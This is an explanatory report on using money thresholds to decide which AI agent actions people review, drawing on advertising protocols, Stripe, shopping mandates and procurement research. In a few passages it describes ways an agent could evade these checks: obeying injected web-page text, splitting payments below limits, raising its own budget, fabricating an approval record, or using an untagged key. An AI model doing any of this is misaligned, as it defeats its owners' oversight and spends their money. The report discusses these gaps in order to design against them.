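# Monetary value as a proxy for stakes when deciding which AI agent actions humans review

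## How a money threshold decides what a person reviews

An approval threshold is a limit, usually a sum of money, above which a person or software must get someone else's agreement before acting. Companies have long set such limits for staff, letting a junior buyer sign for small purchases and a manager for larger ones, and they now set them for AI agents. For example, an agent with a $500 limit on office equipment orders completes a $480 order alone and holds a $520 order until somebody approves it.

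The amount is a proxy for the stakes, meaning an easily measured substitute for them. The stakes are the loss that follows if the action is wrong and nobody stops it, whoever bears that loss. A $2,000 payment to a fraudster puts $2,000 at stake. Many other actions have stakes far above or below any amount attached to them, and a company that reviews by amount will then check the wrong actions.

### Why people cannot check everything

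An agent is an AI model that acts through tools. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, these include tools for running code, calling other software and messaging other agents. Anthropic elsewhere describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Each use of a tool is an action that a person could, in principle, approve first. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives updating a customer record and sending an email as typical examples, neither of which has a price.

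Agents take too many actions for a person to review them all. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user's permission for each risky command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this left developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that they approved 97% of the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and clicked through prompts that looked familiar.

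Anthropic also measured how this affects the quality of review. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was comparing people with its own automated checker. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so someone guarding a real bank account would probably do better. But the decline over a session fits what practitioners report about themselves.

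Most actions don't need a reviewer. When Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The practical problem is to find the few actions that deserve a person's attention before that person gets too tired to review them carefully.

### The parts of a threshold

In *Approval threshold*, an explainer for the advertising trade, Rijo (2026) divides every approval threshold into a measure, a limit and an escalation path. The measure is what the software compares with the limit. It is usually the value of a single transaction, but it can also be a cumulative total, a departure from a plan or a category of decision. The limit is the number set by whoever delegates the authority. The escalation path determines who receives the request, how that person proves their identity and what happens if nobody answers.

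The escalation path is easy to neglect. If nobody responds to a request within an hour, approving it automatically gives much weaker protection than refusing it. Reviewers can also run out of time, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a limit on how many requests one reviewer handles in a given period. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

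The choice of measure has larger consequences than either of these. A manager can change a limit from $500 to $1,000 in a minute, but changing the measure means changing what information the software must have about every action.

### The rule that a threshold approximates

Four quantities decide whether a review is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it stands, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer overlooks, so its expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − d). The review is the cheaper course when

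p × L × d > c.

The left side is the expected loss that a review would prevent. The rule leaves out the harm done when a reviewer delays or wrongly rejects a good action, but c can include an allowance for both. A missed review occurs when an action satisfies the rule but goes ahead without a person seeing it. A needless review occurs when an action fails the rule but a person reviews it anyway.

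DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a closely related rule in *Act or Escalate?*. They prove that an agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. Their rule amounts to setting d at 1, since a decision handed to a person costs only that person's time.

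Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also weigh expected harm against review cost, but add a term for errors that spread. They imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A seller's web page contains text telling the agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent obeys, paying 20% over the market price forty times before the monthly review. Each order stays within the limit and overpays by at most about 8,300 rupees, but the forty together can overpay by about 333,000. In their model, where the expected harm of an unreviewed action is 0.8 of the review cost, a rule that compared only those two amounts would let every action through. Once errors spread strongly enough, the cheapest policy lets only about 8% through. The figures are illustrative, and Darapaneni et al. acknowledge that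 nobody has yet estimated them for a real deployment.

A money limit is a drastically simplified version of the rule. It assumes that every action is equally likely to be wrong, that reviewers catch every kind of error equally well, and that a wrong action always loses its full price. Under those assumptions, an action is worth reviewing when its price exceeds c ÷ (p × d), where c is the cost of a review, p is the chance that an action is wrong, and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a review costs $5 (five minutes at $60 an hour) and reviewers catch 80% of errors, $500 is the right limit when one action in 80 is wrong. A manager who picks $500 because it is a round number is in effect making all of those assumptions.

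They fail quickly on real work, as three actions by a company's purchasing agent show, with the same $500 limit, c = $5 and d = 0.8.

| Action | Price | p | L | p × L × d | Result of the $500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a laptop that the shop will take back | $900 | 1% | $50 | $0.40 | Needless review |
| Pay a new payee | $2,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $32 | Justified review |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $0 | 1% | $80,000 | $640 | Missed review |

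If the laptop is the wrong model, the company sends it back and loses perhaps $50 in postage and time. A money limit suits the payment to a new payee, because the money may be gone for good and the loss equals the amount paid. Changing the bank details costs nothing at first, but the company loses money later when it pays its invoices into the wrong account.

The missed review is a much larger mistake than the needless one. The needless review costs $5 and prevents 40 cents of loss, so it wastes $4.60. The missed review forgoes an expected saving of $635, about as much as 138 needless reviews waste. No other limit would fix the problem, because ranking the three actions by price puts them in the wrong order. Raising the limit to $1,000 would avoid the needless review of the laptop but still miss the bank details, and a limit low enough to catch a $0 action would send every other action to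 review too.

Needless reviews also make the reviewer less attentive, a harm that the $5 doesn't include. If d fell from 0.8 to the 5% that Anthropic measured late in its sessions, reviewing the payment to the new payee would prevent an expected loss of only $2 and would no longer be worth doing. (Approving payments and approving computer commands are different jobs, so the 5% is only a rough guide.) Reviewing the bank details would still be worth doing, but it would prevent an expected loss of $40, far less than before. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for designers, in which too many prompts lead people to approve by reflex and too few allow irreversible damage.

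A company with a fixed reliability target must send more cases to people when its reviewers are less reliable. *READY or Not* (2026) tested how many cases an organisation must send to people to reach such targets. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person. The extra reviews tend to make reviewers even less reliable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring reviewers' performance by adding harmless-looking but wrong requests to the queue, with the action itself blocked, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

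### Why companies use money all the same

To apply the full rule, a company would need p, L and d for every action, and it usually has none of them. The agent's own estimate of p is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy almost correctly on average, but underestimated it by 38 percentage points in one group of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of decisions about toxic comments. Estimating L is even harder because it requires predicting what will happen after a mistake.

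The amount, by contrast, is already in the payment request. It also puts unlike tasks on one scale, so a finance director can apply the same ceiling to an agent that buys laptops and one that books hotels. Software can enforce the ceiling with a single comparison outside the model, where misleading text on a web page can't alter the check. The imaginary purchasing agent was misled by such text forty times but never placed an order above 50,000 rupees. Managers also understand spending ceilings. As Rijo notes, corporate policies on delegated authority set one for each role long before software agents existed.

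Public guidance on human review covers more than money but gives no unit for measuring stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and calls for matching human decisions to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology regulator, recommends checkpoints for "high-stakes or irreversible actions". An engineer still has to turn "high-stakes" into a condition that a program can test, and money is the most readily available measure. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) uses money this way, naming large transactions as an automatic trigger for review. Its other example is clinical recommendations, whose stakes a money threshold doesn't capture.

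### Money as one trigger among several

Some designers keep the money limit and add other conditions beside it. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook for engineers, gives a rule with three triggers. The agent must escalate if any of these holds:

- its estimated chance of success is below a confidence threshold;
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions;
- the cost is above the agent's autonomous spending limit.

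Joining the triggers with "or" can only add reviews. A person still has to review the $900 laptop because it is over the spending limit, even if it is easy to return. To skip that review, a company needs a rule that approves some actions automatically. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes software that first blocks forbidden actions, then approves those on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. A returnable purchase from a known shop could go on the low-risk list, if someone is willing to keep the list up to date.

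Whether a person reviews the change of bank details depends on the other two triggers, the confidence threshold and the list of irreversible actions. An agent that is 99% sure of the change would pass most confidence thresholds. But with $80,000 at stake and a review cost of $5, under the cost rule a person should review it unless the agent is more than 99.99% sure. For the laptop, 87.5% is enough. A single confidence threshold has the same weakness as a single money limit, because it treats actions with very different stakes alike. The list of irreversible actions helps only if whoever wrote it counted the change as irreversible. An engineer might well call it reversible because restoring the old account number takes seconds, although the payments that follow the change may not be.

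A person, or an agent pursuing its task, can avoid review by splitting one large payment into several that each stay below the limit. The amount can also be wrong, because software often calculates it from a price feed that may be out of date or manipulated. Many of the most damaging actions an agent can take also have no price.

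## Spending limits for advertising and shopping agents

Some of the most detailed public rules on what an agent may spend come from online advertising. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard for messages between software that buys advertising space and software that sells it. AgenticAdvertising.org, the industry group that publishes it, states in *Pioneering a more intelligent, human-centric advertising future* that people should stay involved in "decisions with real consequences". The group doesn't mention money in that principle, but many of the protocol's mechanisms for applying it deal with budgets.

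Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, said that neither AdCP nor its main rival runs at scale yet (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). AdCP's documents are therefore good evidence of how its designers meant the limits to work, but not of how well they work in practice.

### One purchase through the Ad Context Protocol

Rijo's explainer on approval thresholds summarises an example from AdCP's documentation. An advertiser gives an agent a $50,000 campaign plan. The agent may move up to $5,000 between sellers on its own and spend up to $20,000 in a single transaction. It then proposes to spend $25,000 on connected television, which is advertising in programmes streamed to a television set.

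Before the agent can buy anything, the buyer registers a plan with a governance agent, a separate program that checks purchases against the plan. The plan contains the total budget, the policies that apply and a setting for whether a person must review every decision. It can also divide the budget among channels such as video and audio. Each change to the plan gets a new version number, and each check applies to one version, so an approval doesn't carry over when the plan changes.

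The buying agent then sends the governance agent the full order that it intends to place. The governance agent can give three answers:

- **Approved.** The purchase may go ahead, but only until the approval expires.
- **Denied.** The governance agent must give at least one reason.
- **Conditions.** The governance agent lists the changes it needs, and the buying agent must make them and submit the order again.

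A reason can carry a confidence score between 0 and 1. AdCP's technical reference contrasts a definite violation, scored 0.95, with a possible one, scored 0.6, that depends on who turns out to be in the advertisement's audience.

The check cannot return "ask a person" as an answer. A draft of version 3.0 removed a separate status for escalated orders, and the check now stays open while a person decides. In the example, the $25,000 television order is $5,000 over the transaction limit, so it goes to a human approver. The approver allows it on condition that the seller reports on delivery every week instead of once at the end of the campaign. The order was reviewed because of its price, but the approver improved the reporting and left the price unchanged.

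Under version 3.0, a seller with a governance agent configured must also consult it, using the seller's own credentials, before committing any budget. This second check should still stop a purchase if the buying agent skips its own check because of a bug or a misleading web page. The approval is sent as a digitally signed token that names the buyer, the seller, the stage of the purchase and an expiry time, which makes it hard to forge or reuse. Version 3.1 requires sellers to verify the signature, which was optional under version 3.0.

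This protection has a gap because not every seller takes part. AdCP's guide for AI agents that use the protocol describes campaign governance as experimental in version 3.0, and sellers have to declare support for it. An advertiser who relies on the second check needs to prevent the agent from buying from sellers that don't perform it.

After the purchase, the buyer reports how much money it has committed, and the governance agent updates the remaining budget. An audit record stores the approval, the approver's identity and the condition about weekly reports. It also has to record whether the governance agent was enforcing its limits at the time, because AdCP lets a company first run the checks in an audit or advisory mode to see which purchases the limits would block. According to AdCP's *Release notes*, records from trial runs and real enforcement looked identical until version 3.0.1 added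 the mode to each entry.

In the example, the $20,000 limit determines which orders a person reviews, and the $50,000 total caps what the campaign can lose. The agent could spend the whole $50,000 without review by placing orders of $20,000, $20,000 and $10,000, if they fit the rest of the plan. The $5,000 limit keeps the agent close to the division of money that the advertiser agreed to. AdCP's *Build a Governance Agent*, a guide for developers, lists the total budget, the review setting and any custom policies among the things to check a purchase against. It doesn't list a limit per transaction, so whoever builds the governance agent presumably has to add one as a custom policy.

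### Why version 3.0 separated money from human review

Before version 3.0, released on April 22, 2026, an AdCP plan had one setting for the agent's spending authority, with three levels: full, limited and, at the bottom, human approval required. Version 3.0 replaced it with two settings: the amount of budget the agent may move on its own, which the buyer can set to unlimited, and a yes-or-no flag that requires a person to review every decision in the plan.

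As legal grounds for the change, AdCP cites Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. The protocol now rejects any plan for housing, lending, employment or pharmaceutical advertising that has the review flag turned off. This rule applies at any budget, so a $200 plan to advertise a job needs human review even though a $500,000 plan to advertise lemonade may not.

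This amounts to admitting that a money limit can't be the only trigger. Suppose an agent spends $300 advertising a flat and excludes families with children from the audience. No sensible spending limit would stop a $300 order. The advertiser may even get good value, since the flat finds a tenant. No figure in the order reflects the loss to families who never learn that the flat was available.

The flag depends on somebody labelling the campaign correctly. The protocol asks buyers to declare the relevant policy categories, and a governance agent can turn the flag on automatically when a policy requires it, but both safeguards could miss a job advertisement that reaches the system as general brand promotion. Once the flag is on, the reviewer also has to approve every decision in the plan, and the trivial ones wear down the reviewer's attention. It would be better to review the choice of audience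 carefully and let small budget changes through, but a single flag for the whole plan doesn't allow that.

### Other advertising systems

AdCP's main rival is AAMP, a set of standards from IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body. According to The Desk (2026), AAMP version 2.3 requires human approval for spending outside "value-based thresholds". Rijo examined the code of AAMP's open-source buying agent and found it stricter than that phrase suggests, since every booking waits for approval unless someone has turned on automatic approval. The code also caps any single proposal to move money at 30% of the total budget.

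A percentage limit adjusts to the size of the campaign without anyone having to reset it, but the possible loss grows too. On the $50,000 plan in AdCP's example, 30% is $15,000, three times the example's $5,000 limit. On a $10 million plan, it is $3 million. A percentage suits a company that cares about keeping to its plan, while a fixed sum is better for one that can't afford to lose more than a certain amount.

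PubMatic, which runs a marketplace for advertising space, sets spending limits for its whole platform, and each buyer can add more. If an agent exceeds its authority, it stops, and the approver must sign in with a one-time passcode before the order can proceed. destinationCRM reported in *PubMatic Launches Governance Architecture for Agentic Advertising on AgenticOS* that, for buyers who already use AdCP, PubMatic's system independently checks every transaction that reaches its platform, whichever agent sent it. Administrators set up the rules by describing them in ordinary language. This is convenient, but the software could turn "$5,000 a week" into "$5,000 an order", so an administrator should check the resulting rule before relying on it.

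Other companies don't let the model spend at all. Fluency, which says it manages $3 billion a year in advertising budgets, uses conventional software to make purchases according to the advertiser's rules, and the advertiser's team approves each campaign before it starts. Rijo describes this as a threshold of zero for the model.

### Stripe's approval rules

Stripe processes payments for businesses, and its approval rules start from the kind of action. An administrator first chooses an action, such as creating a refund or changing a bank account, and can then add conditions. As Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains, these can concern:

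- the amount, such as refunds above a certain sum;
- the actor, which can be a member of staff or an AI agent;
- the rate, meaning the number of requests in a given period.

The administrator can combine conditions with "and" or "or", and chooses whether a matching action waits for approval or fails outright. If nobody approves a request within 14 days, it expires and the action is not carried out.

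Because the amount is optional, Stripe's rules can cover actions that have no price. For example, a company can require approval whenever someone adds a bank account or invites a new administrator. Stripe's default rules for agents cover refunds, payments, transfers, payouts, currency conversions and subscription cancellations. A limit on payments wouldn't apply to cancelling a subscription, because no money is sent, but the business loses future income and the customer may lose a service. The default rules don't cover changes to bank accounts, so a company that wants a person to review them has to add that rule itself.

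The rate condition partly deals with an agent that makes many small payments. Suppose a company requires approval for any refund over $100 and for any refund beyond an agent's 20th in an hour. The agent can still refund $2,000 an hour without approval, or $48,000 a day. The rule slows the loss and may give someone time to notice it, but the company would need a limit on the running total to cap it. Counting requests also treats 20 refunds of $2 the same as 20 refunds of $100.

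Stripe allows only one active rule for each action. A company therefore apparently can't combine human review with a firm ceiling, for example by sending refunds over $500 to a reviewer and blocking those over $10,000.

### Limits for shoppers

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a shopper has authorised. If the shopper is present, they sign the exact basket and price, so the agent has no spending authority of its own. If they want the agent to act later, for instance by buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, they sign instructions in advance that can include a price limit, a time and other conditions.

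The signed mandate gives the shop and the bank evidence of what the shopper agreed to. If the mandate allows $200 for two tickets and the agent pays $350, the shopper can show that the agent had no authority to spend that much. If the agent pays $190 for seats behind a pillar, the mandate helps only if the shopper specified a clear view.

| System | What the software measures | Who sets the limit | What happens above it |
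|---|---|---|---|
| AdCP's worked example | Order value, money moved between sellers, total budget | The advertiser or its agency | A person decides on the oversized order |
| AAMP's buying agent | Share of the budget moved | The code's default is 30% | The software caps the proposal, and bookings wait for approval by default |
| PubMatic | Budget thresholds | PubMatic and the buyer | The agent stops until an approver signs in |
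| Stripe | Kind of action, amount, actor, request rate | The account's administrators | The action waits for a reviewer or fails |
| AP2, for later purchases | Price, time and other conditions | The shopper | The mandate doesn't cover the purchase |

### The case for a hard cap

An approval threshold sends a large action to a person for review, while a hard cap blocks it even if a person would approve it. Stripe's choice between requiring approval and blocking an action is a choice between these two kinds of limit.

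A cap on total spending is useful because it requires none of the estimates behind the cost rule for reviews, such as how often the agent is wrong. If an agent can spend at most $50,000 on a campaign, the advertiser can lose at most $50,000 of campaign money, even if every purchase is a mistake. This holds whether the agent misread its instructions, believed a fraudulent website or deliberately ignored its owner. The cap also applies equally to every purchase, whereas a human reviewer gets tired after dozens of requests in a day.

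Spending limits work only if they are enforced outside the model. IAB Tech Lab told The Desk that every path that commits spending in AAMP is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies fixed rules and gives the same result each time.

A cap also lets a company extend its trust gradually. It can start an agent at $500 a week, review the purchases, and raise the limit if they are sensible. The company risks at most $500 in the first week while it learns how often the agent makes mistakes.

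The bound holds only if the software counts spending correctly, which can go wrong when orders arrive close together or are sent twice. Suppose a plan has $20,000 left and the agent requests two $20,000 orders within a second. In AdCP, the remaining budget changes when the buyer reports a completed purchase. Unless the governance agent reserves the money as soon as it approves the first order, it will approve both and the campaign will overspend by $20,000. A seller might also charge twice if a connection fails and the agent resends an order. Version 3.0 of AdCP requires a unique key on every order so that sellers can recognise a repeat, but it also lets a seller declare that it doesn't support this, in which case the buyer has to check for duplicates itself.

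The cap must also cover every way the agent can pay. An agent with a $50,000 advertising plan and a company credit card can spend $50,000 plus whatever the card allows.

### What a cap leaves open

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can waste, but the agent can still waste the full amount. An advertising agent with a $50,000 cap could spend all of it on advertisements that nobody sees. A large company may be able to tolerate that loss, but a shopper whose agent spends a $900 monthly allowance on the wrong things may not be able to pay the rent. The cap therefore has to be an amount the owner can afford to lose, which is often much smaller than the amount the owner wants the agent to manage.

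The limit also covers only the money the agent pays out. An $800 advertisement that makes a false medical claim could bring the advertiser a fine many times larger, and could harm people who believe it. Advertisers already know that price is a poor guide to this sort of damage, and AdCP gives them tools that don't depend on price. They can list websites and programmes where their advertisements must not appear, and write rules about content. One of AdCP's examples is a car manufacturer that blocks violent content and flags articles containing the word "accident".

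These rules mostly protect the advertiser's reputation. They protect people outside the transaction only through the policies on regulated subjects, such as housing and lending, which cover dangers that a legislator or the protocol's designers have already recognised. A spending cap protects the person who owns the money, and the families in the housing example would be no better off if the landlord's limit were $300 or $30.

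### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

These limits do little if the agent can raise them. AdCP's documentation describes the boundary as a human decision and adds, "The agent cannot change it." Whether that is true depends on who holds the company's credentials. AdCP's guide for AI agents includes the command that registers and updates plans, and that command sets both the total budget and the review flag. An agent with permission both to update plans and to buy advertising can raise a $50,000 budget to $500,000 and then pass every check. The plan's new version number would help an auditor discover the change later, but the money would already be committed.

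Turning off the review flag is harder because AdCP requires a record with a written reason of at least 20 characters, an approver's email address and an approval no more than 24 hours old. But a language model can write a plausible reason and fill in an email address in seconds. The record is therefore weak evidence of human approval unless the governance agent also confirms that the named person gave it, as PubMatic does with its passcode.

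Stripe's design is more careful on this point. By default, only administrators can create or edit the rules. A company can also require a second person to approve any change, and nobody can approve their own request. The design's weak point is that the rules for agents apply to agent-tagged keys, which are credentials that a company has marked as belonging to an agent. If a developer gives the agent an ordinary key instead, Stripe can't tell from the key that an agent is using it, and the default rules for agents don't apply.

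## Public purchases and cash deposits kept just under a limit

An agent that can't change its spending limit can still change the size of its purchases, as people do when they know the limit. The best-known way is to split one large transaction into several, but officials also shrink a purchase to fit under the limit or abandon it. US federal purchasing and US cash deposit reporting have used fixed, public limits for decades, so they show how people respond to limits and how well different rules work.

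### What the federal purchase limits spare a buyer

Rijo notes that a 1994 law created two limits for federal officials, a "micro-purchase" threshold of $2,500 and a "simplified acquisition" threshold of $100,000. Both have risen several times since. They last rose on October 1, 2025, to $15,000 and $350,000, under the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a final rule from the agencies that write the government's purchasing regulations.

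Below the lower limit, an official can buy without asking for competing quotes, according to Centre Law Group's *Inflation Updates to FAR Thresholds*. Between the two limits, the official can compare informal quotations and choose. Buying above the higher limit takes much more work. According to *Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021), the official writes an evaluation plan, a team scores the bids against it, the official negotiates with the leading bidders, and firms can formally protest the decision.

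A dollar limit makes sense for reviewing purchases because it lets the government focus on the few contracts that account for most of the spending. In Carril's data, contracts above $5 million made up less than 1% of contracts but more than 80% of spending.

Moving a low limit affects more purchases than moving a high one, because small purchases are more common. The FAR Council counted about 49,000 awards a year between $10,000 and $15,000, which no longer need competing quotes, but only about 5,000 between $250,000 and $350,000.

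The limits also vary with the circumstances. The micro-purchase threshold is $2,000 for some construction work and $25,000 for domestic purchases in a declared disaster. The higher limit, for simplified purchases, rises from its normal $350,000 to $1 million in a disaster. Under the cost rule for reviews, a review in an emergency has to prevent a larger loss to be worth doing, because delay does more harm.

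The regulation that Carril quotes forbids officials to break up a large requirement "merely to permit use of simplified acquisition procedures." The word "merely" makes the rule depend on the official's reasons. If an office buys 20 laptops in March and 20 more in June, an auditor who sees only the two amounts can't tell whether the office split one order or hired more staff.

### How economists measure clustering

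Economists look for manipulation by sorting contracts into narrow price ranges, called bins, and counting the contracts in each. Without a limit, the counts should change smoothly from one bin to the next. If buyers are avoiding a limit, the counts will be unusually high just below it and unusually low just above it, a pattern called bunching.

The following invented figures show the pattern around a $100,000 limit.

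| Contract value | Expected without a limit | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,001–$90,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| $90,001–$100,000 | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| $100,001–$110,000 | 92 | 42 | −50 |
| $110,001–$120,000 | 85 | 55 | −30 |
| $120,001–$130,000 | 79 | 79 | 0 |

The bin just below the limit has 60 more contracts than expected, and the two bins above it have 80 fewer. If 60 buyers reduced their purchases to stay under the limit, the other 20 contracts probably never happened because the buyers thought the extra procedure wasn't worth it.

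The expected column is difficult to fill in because nobody can observe its values. One method is to fit a smooth curve to the bins far from the limit and extend it across the gap. This can mislead because people like round numbers, so a spike at $100,000 might appear without any rule. A better method is to compare the data before and after a change in the law. If the spike appears when a limit is introduced, or moves when the limit moves, a fondness for round numbers can't explain it.

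Officials can keep a contract under the limit by reducing its value or by splitting it into several, and the histogram doesn't show which they did. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found that officials in Colombia did both. The difference matters to whoever designs the limit, because splitting avoids review without changing total spending, whereas reducing a contract's value lowers spending.

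### Czech contracts and hidden owners

In July 2006 the Czech Republic introduced new limits below which public bodies could choose which firms to invite to bid, provided they invited at least five. Above the limits, they had to follow stricter rules on openness. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts bunched just below the new limits, mostly in construction and services and less in goods.

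The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), and may differ from the published ones. The data covered more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. After the reform, the number of construction contracts just below the limit exceeded the smooth curve's prediction by 581, more than nine times the curve's average count for one bin. Adding goods and services brought the excess to 1,364 contracts, or about 11% of all contracts awarded through the new procedure.

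Palguta and Pertold also compared the number of contracts in each price range before and after the reform. In the range just below the limit, the number rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The construction spike stayed at the legal limit from year to year, so officials were evidently responding to the limit. If they had really needed projects of one particular size, the spike would have moved up as those projects became more expensive.

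Public bodies could easily keep a purchase just under the limit, because the law applied the limit to the value they themselves had estimated before inviting bids.

Buyers can legitimately prefer a simpler procedure because it saves time, so Palguta and Pertold looked at who won the contracts. At the time, Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, which made their owners untraceable. After the reform, the chance that such a company won a construction contract just below the limit roughly tripled, rising by about three percentage points. Relative to the official estimate, these companies' final prices were also about nine percentage points higher than those of traceable companies near the limit. The gap was about six points for services, and there was no clear effect for goods.

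This is indirect evidence of corruption. It doesn't identify any official who took a bribe, and most contracts just below the limit still went to companies with known owners. But it is hard to see why a hidden owner would make a road better or justify a higher price.

### American contracts did better with less review

Carril studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. The simplified acquisition threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal year 2011. Contracts clustered just below $100,000 before that year and just below $150,000 after it, with spikes at both during the year itself.

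Carril found little sign of splitting, the obvious explanation for the clustering. The clustering looked almost the same among offices that had bought only once from a given firm during the year, which can't have divided an order into several contracts with that firm, and among offices that had bought a given product only once, which can't have divided an order between several suppliers. If offices had been splitting orders, the number of contracts should also have fallen after the limit rose, because splitting would have become less necessary. Instead, it grew by about 4,000 a year, and annual spending grew by more than $500 million.

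Carril concluded that officials had been reducing the size of some purchases and dropping others. About two-thirds of the extra contracts above the old limit were purchases that would not otherwise have happened. An inspector who looked only for split orders would have missed most of the limit's effect.

Contracts under the lighter rules also performed better. The clearest comparison is between $100,000 and $150,000, where contracts needed the full procedure before the change and mostly didn't afterwards. With the lighter procedure:

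- cost overruns fell by about $2,800 per contract, or 32%;
- delays fell by 5.7 days on average, or 7%;
- later modifications and terminations each fell by about 7.5%.

The share of contracts signed in the last week of the fiscal year, when offices hurry to spend expiring budgets, fell by a tenth.

The improvement was small, about 0.03 standard deviations on a combined index of all five measures. The two groups of contracts also differed, because the later one included purchases that officials would once have abandoned. Carril argues that if the full procedure had been screening out wasteful purchases, this difference should have made the later group look worse. The results barely changed after accounting for the product and the office. A larger limitation is that none of the five measures shows whether the government paid a fair price. An overpriced contract delivered on time scores well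 on all of them, and overpricing is what Palguta and Pertold found in the Czech Republic.

Carril's economic model helps explain why the two countries differ. It divides officials into those who act in the government's interest and those who overpay through corruption or laziness. The full procedure stops the second group from overpaying but burdens everyone. Carril estimated that this burden averaged $12,800 per contract and that the first group handled more than 82% of purchases.

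For a rough calculation with the cost rule, suppose the remaining 18% of purchases would be overpriced and the full procedure would catch every one. The procedure would then pay for itself only if the average overpayment exceeded $12,800 ÷ 0.18, or about $71,000, which is nearly half the price of a $150,000 contract. Using a fuller model, Carril estimated the best limit at $345,000, close to the current $350,000, but the data were from before 2011 and prices have risen since.

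If more officials were corrupt, the best limit would be lower. Carril also cites research from Italy in which contracts performed better when officials had more discretion, even where the risk of corruption rose. The right amount of review therefore depends on the buyers as well as the price.

### Cash reports and the $10,000 limit

US banks, casinos and money services businesses must report any customer's cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The Treasury set that limit in 1972 and, unlike the purchase limits, it has never been adjusted for inflation. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023.

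In 1987 the Treasury began requiring institutions to add transactions together because people were splitting cash payments to avoid a report. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, covers all of a bank's domestic branches. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must treat them as one $11,000 deposit, whatever the customer's reasons, provided it "has knowledge" that both are by or for the same person.

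Breaking up transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, is also a separate offence. A café that deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what it took in that day has done nothing wrong, but it would be committing a crime if it chose that amount to avoid a report. The deposits would be the same in both cases, so a prosecutor needs other evidence of intent.

A rule that adds up amounts is much easier to apply than a rule about intent, because a computer can do the sum. It also catches people who split a transaction innocently. But it works only within a fixed period and only when the bank can connect the transactions. A rule about intent has no fixed period, but someone has to investigate each suspected case to confirm it. US banks reported more than 900,000 suspected structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO.

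Adding transactions together takes extra work. Banks told GAO that they had to combine cash from tellers, machines and armoured vans. One large bank recorded who carried out each transaction of $500 or more, in case later ones took the day's total over $10,000, while three others waited until the $10,000 limit. It can also be hard to decide whose transactions to combine. FinCEN once had to rule on a person who owned three incorporated businesses and used money from one account to pay the others' expenses, and it later issued more guidance on when a bank must combine the cash of businesses with a common owner.

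Cash reports that combine several transactions do reach investigators. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) covers investigations by the US tax agency's criminal branch. Of those opened in fiscal 2025 that had a cash report on a main subject, 89.1% had at least one combined report. Many of these subjects may not have been trying to avoid a report, since any shop that makes two deposits a day can produce a combined one.

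### Twenty million reports a year

ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2024. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened only 5.4% of the reports from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's main system, although some agencies also use copies on their own computers. Adjusting the reporting limit for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year.

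Unread reports can still be useful. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to their investigations, mostly as a database to search once they had a suspect. Officials also said the limit forces criminals to change their behaviour, which can expose them in other ways. However, 90% of agencies said they could have used reports of suspicious activity instead, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient.

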